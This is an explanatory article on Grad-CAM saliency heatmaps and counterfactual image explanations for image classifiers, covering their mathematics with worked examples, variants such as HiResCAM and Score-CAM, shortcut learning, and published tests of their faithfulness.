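# Grad-CAM heatmaps and counterfactual images for explaining image classifiers

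## What heatmaps and counterfactual images claim to explain

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "pneumonia". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from millions of numerical weights set by training on labelled examples. Nobody can read the reasons for a particular decision off those weights, so researchers have built tools that explain single decisions after the fact. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) lays a coloured heatmap, also called a saliency map, over the picture to mark the regions that supported a label. A counterfactual image is a copy of the picture edited just enough to change the classifier's answer.

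### From a photograph to an answer

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) illustrates its method with a photograph of a dog and a cat. One of the paper's classifiers is VGG-16, a convolutional neural network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, including "boxer" (the dog breed) and "tiger cat".

VGG-16 receives the photograph as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel, one for each colour. Its first layer slides filters, which are small patterns of weights, across this grid. At each position, the network multiplies a filter's weights by the pixel values underneath and writes the sum into a new grid, called a feature map. The feature map has high numbers where the picture resembles the filter's pattern. Later layers apply filters to the feature maps of earlier ones, and the grids shrink along the way, so late filters tend to respond to larger and more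 complex things, such as fur or an ear. The last convolutional layer produces 512 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells. Each cell lines up with a square of 16 by 16 pixels in the photograph, but its value also depends on the pixels around that square.

Up to this point the network keeps a rough record of where things are. The remaining layers mix all the cells together and produce one number for each category, the class score or logit. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

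P(c) = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

S_c is the score for class c, and the sum runs over all classes. For the photograph, VGG-16 gave "boxer" a probability of 0.40 and "tiger cat" less than 0.2, with the rest spread over the other 998 classes.

Grad-CAM starts from the class score rather than the class probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) justified such a choice in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* by noting that the probability of one class can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. For example, if a classifier with two classes gives scores of 2 for cat and 3 for dog, the probability of cat is 0.27. If the dog score drops to 1, the probability of cat rises to 0.73, though the cat score has not changed.

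A gradient describes how much an output changes for a small change in each input. If a score is S = 3a + 0.5b, raising a by 0.1 raises the score by 0.3, and raising b by 0.1 raises it by 0.05. The gradient is the pair of slopes (3, 0.5), which is the same for all values of a and b because the formula is linear. A deep network is far from linear, but Simonyan and colleagues pointed out that a linear formula approximates it near a given image, with slopes that differ from image to image. A single backward pass through the network computes the slopes for all pixels in an image.

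A large slope does not imply a large contribution. If a is 0.2 and b is 4, the score is 0.6 + 2.0 = 2.6, and b contributes most of it even though the slope of a is six times as steep. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of 57 papers, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) name this as the weakness of gradient-based heatmaps, because gradients measure local sensitivity, which may not match what caused the output.

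### Two claims that could be false

To test a heatmap or a counterfactual image, one must first put its claim into words, because a picture by itself is neither true nor false. The claim of a Grad-CAM heatmap for the class "cat" can fairly be worded as "These regions raised the score for cat." The word "raised" fits because Selvaraju and colleagues keep only the features with a positive influence on the chosen class. If a classifier with only two classes, cat and dog, answers "cat", the claim of a counterfactual image is "With this change the answer would have been dog."

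The explanation a heatmap gives for a cat score is false if the score would have been much the same whatever the highlighted regions contained. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat heatmaps as claims that can be false in this way and that researchers can stress-test. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) sets a demanding rule for software that detects AI-made pictures. A heatmap counts as an explanation only if deleting the highlighted area changes the score more than deleting an area chosen without knowledge of the detector, for instance at random. A heatmap also doesn't specify what the highlighted region is being compared with. A region may raise the cat score relative to a grey patch but not relative to a patch of similar fur.

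A counterfactual explanation looks easier to check, because one can run the classifier on the edited image and see whether the prediction changes. But the edit must also be small to explain the prediction. Replacing the whole photograph with a picture of another dog would also change the prediction. *Explaining in Style*, the 2021 paper that introduced the counterfactual method StylEx, rules out such a swap because it alters nearly every feature at once and isolates none of them. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) ask, "what minimal change to this image would flip the model's prediction?"

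The idea of a counterfactual explanation comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They define it as a statement that the output would have been different if certain variables had taken other values while all the rest stayed the same. Ideally it describes the "closest possible world" with the other outcome. In their standard example, a bank customer who earns £30,000 learns that the bank would have granted her the loan if she earned £45,000. Several such statements can be true of one decision, since the bank might also have approved a smaller loan, so a single counterfactual does not list everything that mattered. A counterfactual can also be true of the model without being true of the world outside it. Wachter and colleagues imagine someone who trusts a person because she is a Capricorn. "Had she been born in another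 month, he would not have trusted her" correctly describes his belief, even if star signs have little to do with honesty.

The two claims also differ in content, because a heatmap marks a location in the image, while a counterfactual image shows a change to it. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows three portraits that a classifier sorted into the age groups 3–7, 25–32 and over 60. The heatmaps mark the eye region in all three, but when the researchers traced which internal features had mattered, they found different evidence for different ages. Large irises and round eyes supported the youngest label, while heavy wrinkles and pronounced tear sacs were among the evidence for the oldest.

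*Explaining in Style* (2021) points out that heatmaps deal poorly with size and colour, which aren't tied to a particular place in an image, and that they mark areas that could be changed but don't show how to change them. In its example of a counterfactual for a cat-and-dog classifier, larger pupils would lower the probability of "cat" by 10%. This limitation of heatmaps can affect what people notice. In the user study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw heatmaps mentioned legs, tails and bellies more often, while those who didn't see them mentioned colour and background more often.

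A counterfactual also compares the classifier's answer with a specific alternative. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, discuss a seabird that a classifier labels a crested auklet. A heatmap might mark its crown, neck and beak, but a red-faced cormorant shares many of those features. The paper's method explains why the answer was auklet and not cormorant by highlighting the beak. If the bird had a beak like the cormorant's, it would have looked more like a cormorant to the classifier.

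The term "counterfactual explanations" can refer to either heatmaps or altered images. Selvaraju and colleagues use it for heatmaps computed with the sign of the gradient reversed, which mark regions whose removal would make the classifier more confident in a class. More recent work, such as *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), uses it for altered images that change the prediction, and contrasts them with heatmaps.

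### Shortcuts

People want such explanations mainly because a classifier can be right for the wrong reason. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that recognise cows on grass but fail on cows at the beach. It also describes a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data and surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. The classifier had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates differ between hospitals. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a classifier that predicted "horse" from a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph.

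Accuracy tests miss shortcuts because the test pictures usually come from the same source as the training pictures and contain the same cue. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a network trained to separate stars from moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network scored well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned position, not shape. A heatmap that marked the star would be consistent with either rule. A counterfactual image that moved the star to another corner without changing its shape would show which rule the network used.

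Larger and newer models still have this problem. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) trained a network to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on X-rays in which three quarters of the affected patients had a chest drain. A drain is a treatment for the condition, so it can't help identify untreated patients. The network ranked an affected patient above an unaffected one 99.5% of the time when only affected patients had drains, but 23% of the time when only unaffected patients had them. Chance would give 50%. A classifier built on a large pretrained image model also relied on the drain.

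*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) distinguishes a spurious correlation, which may exist in the data without affecting the predictions, from a shortcut, which the model relies on. Explanations of single decisions are supposed to help identify shortcuts. In an early example, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using image search results in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy on more balanced test images rose from 82% to 90%.

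### Faithful, plausible, useful

Whether an explanation exposes a shortcut depends on its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects what the model computed. Plausibility is how closely an explanation matches what a person expects to see. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) illustrates plausibility with a pneumonia heatmap that highlights the parts of the lung where a radiologist would look for the disease. An explanation is useful if it helps someone do a task better, such as predicting the model's next answer or finding its faults.

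A pneumonia classifier might rely entirely on the metal token in the corner of the X-ray. A heatmap that marked the lower left lung could convince a radiologist but would be wrong about the classifier. A heatmap that marked the token would be faithful, even though it would look absurd. How useful a heatmap is depends on the task as well as on the picture. An engineer deciding whether to install the classifier in a second hospital would learn what she needs from the heatmap that marks the token, while a doctor searching for the infection would learn nothing from it.

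An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Improved decisions therefore don't prove that an explanation is faithful. They argue that human approval doesn't prove it either, because people who could judge whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation potentially the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on one to weigh a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

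Faithfulness comes in degrees. Selvaraju and colleagues remark that a completely faithful explanation would be the entire description of the model, which nobody could understand. Any readable explanation leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg ask for methods that are faithful enough for a given purpose. Faithfulness remains difficult to measure. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers still rely on indirect measures that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary with the task and the model. Usefulness can at least be observed directly. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested heatmaps and related methods with 1,150 participants in three realistic scenarios, and the benefit varied widely between scenarios.

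### Origins

Simonyan and colleagues published gradient heatmaps for deep image classifiers in December 2013, and credited a 2010 paper with a similar technique for another kind of classifier. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced class activation mapping (CAM), which adds up the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their importance for a class. CAM works only for networks of a particular design. Grad-CAM, published in October 2016, removed that restriction by using averaged gradients as the weights. Eshghi and colleagues describe how the approach later spread to transformers, a newer type of network that uses numerical codes for image patches instead of feature maps.

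Counterfactual explanations come from philosophy and law. In a 2018 law journal article on automated decisions under European data protection law, Wachter and colleagues sought to help the people affected understand a decision, contest it or get a better one later, without requiring companies to reveal the inner workings of their models. Goyal and colleagues applied the idea to images in 2019 by swapping in regions from a second photograph. Most later methods, including StylEx and FiRe, use generative models to create the edited image.

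## How Grad-CAM turns gradients into a heatmap

Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of one convolutional layer, gives each map a weight for the chosen class, and adds the weighted maps. It extends CAM, which uses the weights of the network's last layer directly.

### Class activation mapping

CAM works for networks with a particular ending. After the last convolutional layer, the network averages each feature map into a single number, a step called global average pooling. One linear layer then multiplies these averages by weights and adds them up to get the class score:

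S_c = b_c + Σ_k w_k · (1/Z) Σ_ij A_k(i,j)

Here A_k(i,j) is the value of feature map k in row i and column j, Z is the number of cells in a map, w_k is the weight that links map k to class c, and b_c is a constant called the bias.

This formula adds up the cells of each map first and then adds up the maps. Since the order of addition makes no difference, one can also start by adding up the maps within each cell:

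S_c = b_c + (1/Z) Σ_ij M_c(i,j), with M_c(i,j) = Σ_k w_k A_k(i,j)

M_c is the class activation map, and its values add up to Z(S_c − b_c). The map therefore divides the whole score, apart from the bias, among the cells. Zhou and colleagues use sums instead of averages and set the bias to zero, so in their version the values add up to the score.

Suppose a network has just two feature maps, A1 = [4, 0; 2, 0] and A2 = [0, 1; 0, 3], where semicolons separate the rows. Their averages are 1.5 and 1. If the weights are 1.2 and −0.4 and the bias is zero, the class score is 1.2 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.4. The class activation map is [4.8, −0.4; 2.4, −1.2]. Its values add up to 5.6, which is four times the score.

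Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, call such a map a "spatial rearrangement" of the evidence in the score. They warn against treating it as an independent check on the decision, because the same feature maps and weights produce both. The identity holds for cells, not pixels. Surrounding pixels also affect a cell, so a high value doesn't prove that the evidence lies in the part of the picture directly underneath.

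The weights differ between classes, so the maps differ too. For one photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues found that the map for "dome" marked the round upper part and the map for "palace" marked the flat lower part. The network had learned only from image labels, with no information about where objects were.

CAM requires a network that ends in global average pooling and a single linear layer, and many popular networks did not. To use CAM on VGG-16 and similar networks, Zhou and colleagues replaced the final layers with this ending and trained the modified networks on 1.3 million images. In most cases, classification accuracy fell by one or two percentage points. CAM used this way explains the modified network, not the original.

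### From gradients to a heatmap

The original VGG-16 has several layers between its last feature maps and the class score, so no single weight links a map to a class. Selvaraju and colleagues fill the gap with averaged gradients:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂A_k(i,j)

heatmap = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k)

The term ∂S_c/∂A_k(i,j) is the gradient of the class score with respect to one cell of one feature map, α_k is the weight of map k, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The example below uses the same two feature maps as before, but in a network with more layers after them.

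The user picks a class, which need not be the predicted one, and a backward pass computes the gradients. Suppose they are [0.8, 0.4; 0, 0] for A1 and [−0.2, −0.2; 0, 0] for A2. Raising the top left cell of A1 by 0.1 would raise the score by about 0.08, but the gradients don't measure how the score would change if a feature disappeared altogether.

Grad-CAM next averages the gradients over each map. The weights are (0.8 + 0.4 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.3 for A1 and −0.1 for A2. In VGG-16, this step turns 100,352 gradients into 512 weights and discards information about where in each map a change would affect the score. In the example, small changes in the bottom row would not affect the score. But in the CAM network above, which had weights of 1.2 and −0.4, every cell of A1 has a gradient of 0.3 and every cell of A2 has a gradient of −0.1. The averages are the same, so Grad-CAM produces the same heatmap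 for both networks, even though they respond differently to the bottom half of the picture.

According to *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026), averaging the gradients assumes that a feature map is equally relevant everywhere. The paper calls this assumption defensible when an object fills the picture but questionable otherwise. The gradients for a small lesion in a medical scan may be large in only a few cells of the feature map, and averaging dilutes them with the gradients of the background.

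The weighted sum of the two maps is 0.3 × A1 − 0.1 × A2 = [1.2, −0.1; 0.6, −0.3]. After this step, a cell's value no longer shows which feature maps contributed to it. A cell with equally strong evidence for and against the class gets a value of zero, just like a cell with no evidence.

ReLU then sets the negative values to zero, which leaves [1.2, 0; 0.6, 0]. Selvaraju and colleagues expect negative cells to belong to other objects in the picture. Without this step, the heatmaps' error in locating objects rose from 59.65% to 74.98% in one comparison. However, ReLU also hides the evidence against the class, and the sum identity no longer holds. In the CAM example, the positive cells add up to 7.2, but the full map adds up to 5.6.

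Software enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the photograph, interpolating the values between cells, and lays it on top. The heatmap's smooth outlines come from this interpolation and carry no extra information about the classifier.

Finally, the software rescales the values so that the largest is one, which gives [1, 0; 0.5, 0] in the example. This hides how strong the evidence was. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered their photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell to about 10⁻²⁰, but the heatmap for "boxer" still marked the dog. They count this as robustness to such attacks. It also means that viewers cannot tell from a bright region whether the classifier gave the class a meaningful probability.

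In networks that end the way CAM requires, Grad-CAM produces the same map as CAM, minus the negative values. The gradient in these networks equals w_k/Z in every cell, so its average is also w_k/Z, and rescaling removes the constant factor 1/Z. Chapagai and colleagues confirmed this on eight chest X-rays. After they multiplied the Grad-CAM values by Z, the two maps differed by at most 0.0000153, while the highest value was 31.25.

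### The choice of layer

Grad-CAM can use any convolutional layer, but people usually use the last one. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that its features are the most closely related to whole objects and their parts, while its grid still preserves their locations. In VGG-16, the heatmaps for "tiger cat" became steadily worse at earlier layers. In a 200-layer network, only heatmaps from the last group of layers located both the cat and the dog.

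The last layer also has the coarsest grid. A tumour that covers 1% of a scan fills about two cells of a 14 by 14 grid, but only half a cell of a 7 by 7 grid. Selvaraju and colleagues suspected that the coarse grid was why their heatmaps missed thin objects such as bicycles. When Zhou and colleagues removed layers from GoogLeNet, another image classifier, so that its final grid was 14 by 14 instead of 7 by 7, it located objects better but classified them worse.

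According to Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, the highest point of a heatmap should fall reliably inside a target only once the target fills about four cells. The highest point always lies at the centre of a cell, so a smaller target can fit between two centres, and no choice of weights can correct this. The researchers tested the idea on brain scans and everyday photographs by combining heatmaps from a coarse and a finer layer. The finer layer stopped helping once the target filled somewhere between 3.3 and 4.5 cells.

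Selvaraju and colleagues compared most of their design choices by how well the heatmaps located objects. A heatmap that covers the object more exactly is not necessarily more faithful, because the classifier may have used only part of the object, or something beside it. Using the absolute values of the gradients reduced the localization error from 59.65% to 58.19%, but the heatmaps looked slightly worse to them, so they kept the original gradients.

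### Guided Grad-CAM and negated gradients

A Grad-CAM heatmap can show that the evidence for "tiger cat" lies on the cat, but it is too coarse to show whether the stripes or the ears mattered. Guided Grad-CAM adds finer detail with guided backpropagation, which computes gradients back to the pixels and sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU. Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the result, pixel by pixel, by the enlarged Grad-CAM heatmap. For "tiger cat", the combined picture shows stripes, pointed ears and eyes, and leaves out the dog.

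Guided backpropagation alone gave nearly identical pictures for the cat and the dog, so the difference between the classes in the combined picture comes almost entirely from the coarse heatmap. The stripes in the combined picture are therefore weak evidence that the network used stripes to recognise a tiger cat, because guided backpropagation would have shown them for the dog class too. The heatmap only selects the part of the picture where they appear.

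Selvaraju and colleagues make heatmaps they call counterfactual explanations by following the same steps with the sign of the gradients reversed. In the example, the weights become −0.3 and 0.1, and the heatmap after ReLU is [0, 0.1; 0, 0.3]. Its nonzero cells are the ones that ReLU set to zero in the ordinary heatmap. For the photograph of the two animals, the counterfactual heatmap for "cat" marks the dog. The method doesn't edit the photograph or run the network again, so it doesn't test the prediction that removing the dog would raise the cat score. Rescaling can also mislead, because it gives the bottom right cell the maximum brightness even though its value of 0.3 is only a quarter of the highest value in the ordinary heatmap.

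### Vision transformers

A vision transformer represents each patch of an image as a list of numbers called a token. Chapagai and colleagues used ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, on X-rays of 320 by 320 pixels. The model divided each X-ray into a 20 by 20 grid of patches and represented each patch with 768 numbers. The first numbers from all the patches form one 20 by 20 grid, the second numbers form another, and so on. One can treat these 768 grids as feature maps and apply Grad-CAM as usual.

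Choosing the layer takes more care in ViT-B/16 than in a convolutional network. ViT-B/16 computes the class score from an additional token, the class token, which collects information from the patches in the attention layers. After the last attention layer, the patch tokens no longer influence the score, so their gradients are zero. Chapagai and colleagues therefore used the patch tokens as they enter that layer.

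The results were poor, and many of the heatmaps were almost uniform. The researchers measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest and compared this with the same measurement for LIME and SHAP, two methods that attribute the score directly to parts of the input picture. A rank correlation of 1 means that two methods put the X-rays in the same order, and 0 means no relation. Grad-CAM's correlation with the other two methods was between 0.08 and 0.22, while the correlation between LIME and SHAP was between 0.51 and 0.62. The researchers tested only one adaptation of Grad-CAM on one transformer, and other layers may give different results.

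### Other ways to combine feature maps

Many later methods also add up feature maps but weight them differently. In the table, g_k(i,j) is the gradient of the class score with respect to cell (i,j) of feature map k, and α_k is the weight of the whole map.

| Method | Rule |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | α_k = average of g_k(i,j) over all cells |
| Grad-CAM++ | α_k = Σ_ij a_k(i,j) · ReLU(g_k(i,j)), with a_k(i,j) computed from second and third derivatives |
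| XGrad-CAM | α_k = Σ_ij g_k(i,j) · A_k(i,j) / (sum of A_k over all cells) |
| Score-CAM | α_k = score for the picture masked with map k, minus score for a baseline picture |
| Ablation-CAM | α_k = (score − score with map k set to zero) / score |
| LayerCAM | cell value = Σ_k ReLU(g_k(i,j)) · A_k(i,j), with no common weight per map |
| Eigen-CAM | α_k = weight of map k in the first principal component of the feature maps |

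Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) designed *Grad-CAM++* to produce heatmaps that cover every object of the class in full. In their example, three feature maps of 80 cells each respond to different parts of an object, in 15, 4 and 2 cells. If the gradient is 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smaller parts fade from the heatmap. Grad-CAM++ gives extra weight to the gradients in maps with fewer active cells, so that all three parts appear equally bright. It also ignores negative gradients, so A2 in the earlier example would get a weight of zero. Fuller coverage makes the explanation more accurate only if the classifier used the whole object.

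XGrad-CAM also averages the gradients, but cells where the feature map is strong count for more. In the earlier example, the top left cell holds two thirds of A1's total, so its gradient of 0.8 counts for two thirds of the average. The feature maps' weights become 0.53 and −0.05 instead of 0.3 and −0.1.

LayerCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient. In the example, this gives [3.2, 0; 0, 0]. The bottom left cell, which Grad-CAM marked at half strength, disappears because its gradient is zero. HiResCAM does the same but also keeps the negative gradients. *MetaCAM* (2023) explains that LayerCAM was designed to recover the fine detail that the last layer's coarse grid loses. LayerCAM's rule makes earlier layers, which have finer grids, more usable.

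Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM avoid gradients, which can be close to zero even for an important feature if the class score has levelled off. Score-CAM (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, uses it as a mask, and runs the network on what remains visible. A map gets a high weight if the visible part is enough for a high class score. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024) also includes a softmax over the weights in its definition of Score-CAM, which makes every weight positive, so no feature map can count against the class.

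Ablation-CAM sets one feature map at a time to zero and measures how far the score falls, as *Cluster-CAM* (2023) describes. In the CAM example, the score was 1.4. Without A1 it would be −0.4, so A1 gets a weight of 1.8/1.4 = 1.29. Without A2 it would be 1.8, so A2 gets a weight of −0.29. These weights already reflect how strong each map is overall, and the method then multiplies them by the maps again. Strong feature maps therefore dominate more than in CAM, and the cells no longer add up to the score.

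Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM run the network once for every feature map, or 512 times for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and a partial backward pass. In tests by Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, Score-CAM was roughly eight times slower than the gradient-based methods. Eshghi and colleagues describe a faster version of Ablation-CAM that removes feature maps in groups.

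Eigen-CAM uses neither gradients nor scores. It finds the combination of feature maps that accounts for most of the variation between cells, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (2025) describes the resulting heatmaps as independent of the class. For the photograph of the dog and the cat, Eigen-CAM would give the same heatmap for "boxer" and "tiger cat". It can show what stands out in the feature maps, but not why the network scored one class higher than another.

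Finer-CAM makes that comparison directly by replacing the class score with the difference between the scores of two similar classes. The heatmap then shows which regions favor, for instance, a crested auklet over a red-faced cormorant. Suppose the example's weights of 0.3 and −0.1 belong to the auklet, and the cormorant's weights are 0.3 and −0.3. If both scores count equally, the weights for the difference are 0 and 0.2. A1 drops out because it supports both birds equally, and the heatmap becomes [0, 0.2; 0, 0.6]. A2 counts against both birds, but less strongly against the auklet, so it becomes evidence for the auklet over the cormorant. With the same photograph and network, the heatmap for the auklet score alone highlights the left column instead of the right.

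### The first tests of Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM automatically in three ways. Their paper appeared first as a preprint, then at a conference in 2017 and in a journal in October 2019. The figures below come from a December 2019 revision in the journal's layout and match those in the early preprint. The 2017 conference version has the same localization and correlation figures but doesn't include the hit rate.

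The localization test used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A program had to name the object in a picture and draw a box around it, and a wrong label or a badly placed box counted as an error. In the "top-5" version, the program could make five guesses. To get a box from a heatmap, the researchers kept the parts above 15% of the heatmap's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region.

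| Method | Network | Wrong label, top-1 | Localization error, top-1 | Localization error, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | VGG-16 | 30.38% | 56.51% | 46.41% |
| CAM | modified VGG-16 | 33.40% | 57.20% | 45.14% |
| Pixel gradients | VGG-16 | 30.38% | 61.12% | 51.46% |
| c-MWP | VGG-16 | 30.38% | 70.92% | 63.04% |

Grad-CAM clearly beat pixel gradients and c-MWP, an earlier method that also works backward from the class score. Its small lead over CAM on the first guess came from better labels. Among pictures with the right label, the box was right in about 62% of cases for Grad-CAM and 64% for CAM. On GoogLeNet, which already ends in global average pooling and a linear layer, both methods had an error of 60.09%, as expected mathematically.

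The second test measured a hit rate. Usually, a heatmap scores a hit if its highest point falls inside an object of the right class. Selvaraju and colleagues made heatmaps for the network's five most likely classes, some of which were not in the picture. They treated a class as absent if its heatmap's highest value stayed below a threshold, and they also counted correct rejections as hits. Grad-CAM reached 70.58% and c-MWP 60.30%. Because these figures include correct rejections, they are not comparable with ordinary hit rates. The paper gives the network as GoogLeNet in a footnote but as VGG-16 in the appendix.

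Both tests compare heatmaps with the positions of objects. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues note that this penalises a faithful heatmap if the classifier relies on an object's surroundings. For example, if a classifier recognises cows by the grass around them, a faithful heatmap would mark the grass and fail the tests.

The third test came closer to measuring faithfulness. The researchers covered patches of a picture one at a time, recorded how the class score changed, and compared the resulting occlusion map with the heatmap. Across 2,510 pictures, Grad-CAM had an average rank correlation of 0.254 with the occlusion maps, compared with 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.220 for c-MWP, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than earlier methods. However, its lead over c-MWP was small, and 0.254 is a weak correlation, so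 the regions Grad-CAM marked often differed from those that changed the score when covered.

Occlusion is also an imperfect standard, because its results depend on patch size. The researchers tried sizes from 10 by 10 to 90 by 90 pixels and considered 35 by 35 a good compromise between sharp results and a smooth appearance. Agreement between Grad-CAM and occlusion also varied with the task, and the correlation was 0.60 for a network that answers written questions about pictures.

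## Why Grad-CAM can highlight regions the classifier did not use

Grad-CAM heatmaps can disagree with occlusion tests partly because Grad-CAM averages gradients. In the example with two feature maps, A1 = [4, 0; 2, 0] and A2 = [0, 1; 0, 3], the gradients were [0.8, 0.4; 0, 0] and [−0.2, −0.2; 0, 0]. Grad-CAM gave the bottom left cell a value of 0.6, half that of the brightest cell, even though both of its gradients were zero.

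Grad-CAM gives all of A1 a single weight, so every cell where A1 is active lights up, whether or not the later layers use that cell. If the bottom left value of A1 rose from 2 to 10 and its gradient stayed at zero throughout, the score would not change, but that cell would become the brightest in the heatmap.

Averaging can also hide a region that matters. Suppose the gradients for A1 were [0.5, 0; −0.5, 0], so that the feature counted for the class at the top of the picture and against it at the bottom. The average would be zero, and A1 would drop out of the heatmap. Draelos and Carin (2020) explain in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that a single weight can only scale a whole feature map or reverse all its signs, so the heatmap loses differences between cells in how the network uses the feature.

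### HiResCAM and its guarantee

HiResCAM, like LayerCAM, leaves out the averaging, but it also keeps the negative gradients:

heatmap(i,j) = ReLU(Σ_k g_k(i,j) · A_k(i,j))

In the example, A1 contributes [3.2, 0; 0, 0] and A2 contributes [0, −0.2; 0, 0]. After ReLU, the heatmap is the same as LayerCAM's, with a blank bottom row. Draelos and Carin published the method in November 2020. Kim, Koo and colleagues had proposed the same formula without the ReLU in January 2020, in *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field*. They argued that the mathematics did not require one weight for a whole feature map.

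Draelos and Carin added a proof for networks in which a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. Such a layer has a separate weight for every cell of every feature map:

S_c = b_c + Σ_k Σ_ij w_k(i,j) · A_k(i,j)

The gradient of the score with respect to a cell is that cell's weight, w_k(i,j). HiResCAM therefore multiplies each cell by its weight, which gives the terms of the sum above, and adds the terms at each location. Before ReLU, the values in the heatmap add up to the score minus the bias. A positive value is the amount by which that location raised the score, and a location whose weights are all zero contributed nothing.

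If the example network ended this way and had a bias of zero, its score would be 3.2 − 0.2 = 3.0. Grad-CAM's values before ReLU add up to only 1.4. Rescaling them to add up to 3.0 would not correct the heatmap, because 0.6 of the 1.4 is assigned to a cell that contributed nothing to the score.

The guarantee covers cells of the last feature maps, not pixels. It also doesn't extend to networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, where a gradient of zero doesn't prove that a cell contributed nothing. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method that offered such a guarantee for every architecture and also produced reliably class-specific heatmaps.

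One experiment measured how far Grad-CAM heatmaps depart from the true contributions, using variants of two common networks, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, that ended in one fully connected layer. The networks were trained to recognise 20 classes in PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of everyday photographs. On the 1,449 validation pictures, the average distance between the Grad-CAM heatmap and the true contributions ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes, both with the ResNet variant. HiResCAM's distance was zero for every class, which follows from the proof rather than the experiment.

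The researchers also asked 42 crowd workers to compare Grad-CAM and HiResCAM heatmaps for 250 combinations of picture and class. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM heatmap to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, they chose Grad-CAM as more focused in 80% of answers and HiResCAM in 13%. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly better with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. Its heatmaps were therefore more plausible, even though they were less faithful to the network. Draelos and Carin suggest that averaging spreads the highlighting over parts of the object that the network didn't use, which helps if the aim is to outline the object.

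The error can also make a sound classifier look faulty. In two chest CT examples, Grad-CAM heatmaps suggested that a network had based lung findings on the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

### Which networks and layers are affected

Networks that end in global average pooling and one linear layer don't have this problem at their last convolutional layer, because all cells of a feature map have the same gradient there and averaging the gradients changes nothing. In these networks, HiResCAM produces the same heatmap as Grad-CAM, which also matches CAM. The standard versions of ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet have this design, which is why Draelos and Carin had to modify two of them for their comparison.

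The agreement holds only for the feature maps that go directly into the pooling step. Cai (2025) points out in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* that these maps are usually not the output of the last convolution, because a normalization step and a ReLU come in between. The ReLU blocks the gradient wherever its input is negative, so the gradients at the convolution differ from cell to cell. Selecting the last convolution in a ResNet, instead of the ReLU after it, brings the averaging error back.

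The choice of layer mattered even more for Swin Transformers, a family of vision transformers that also end in global average pooling. Grad-CAM did far better than heatmaps with random weights at the layer just before pooling, but at an earlier normalization layer in the last block, it did not beat them on any of Cai's three main measures.

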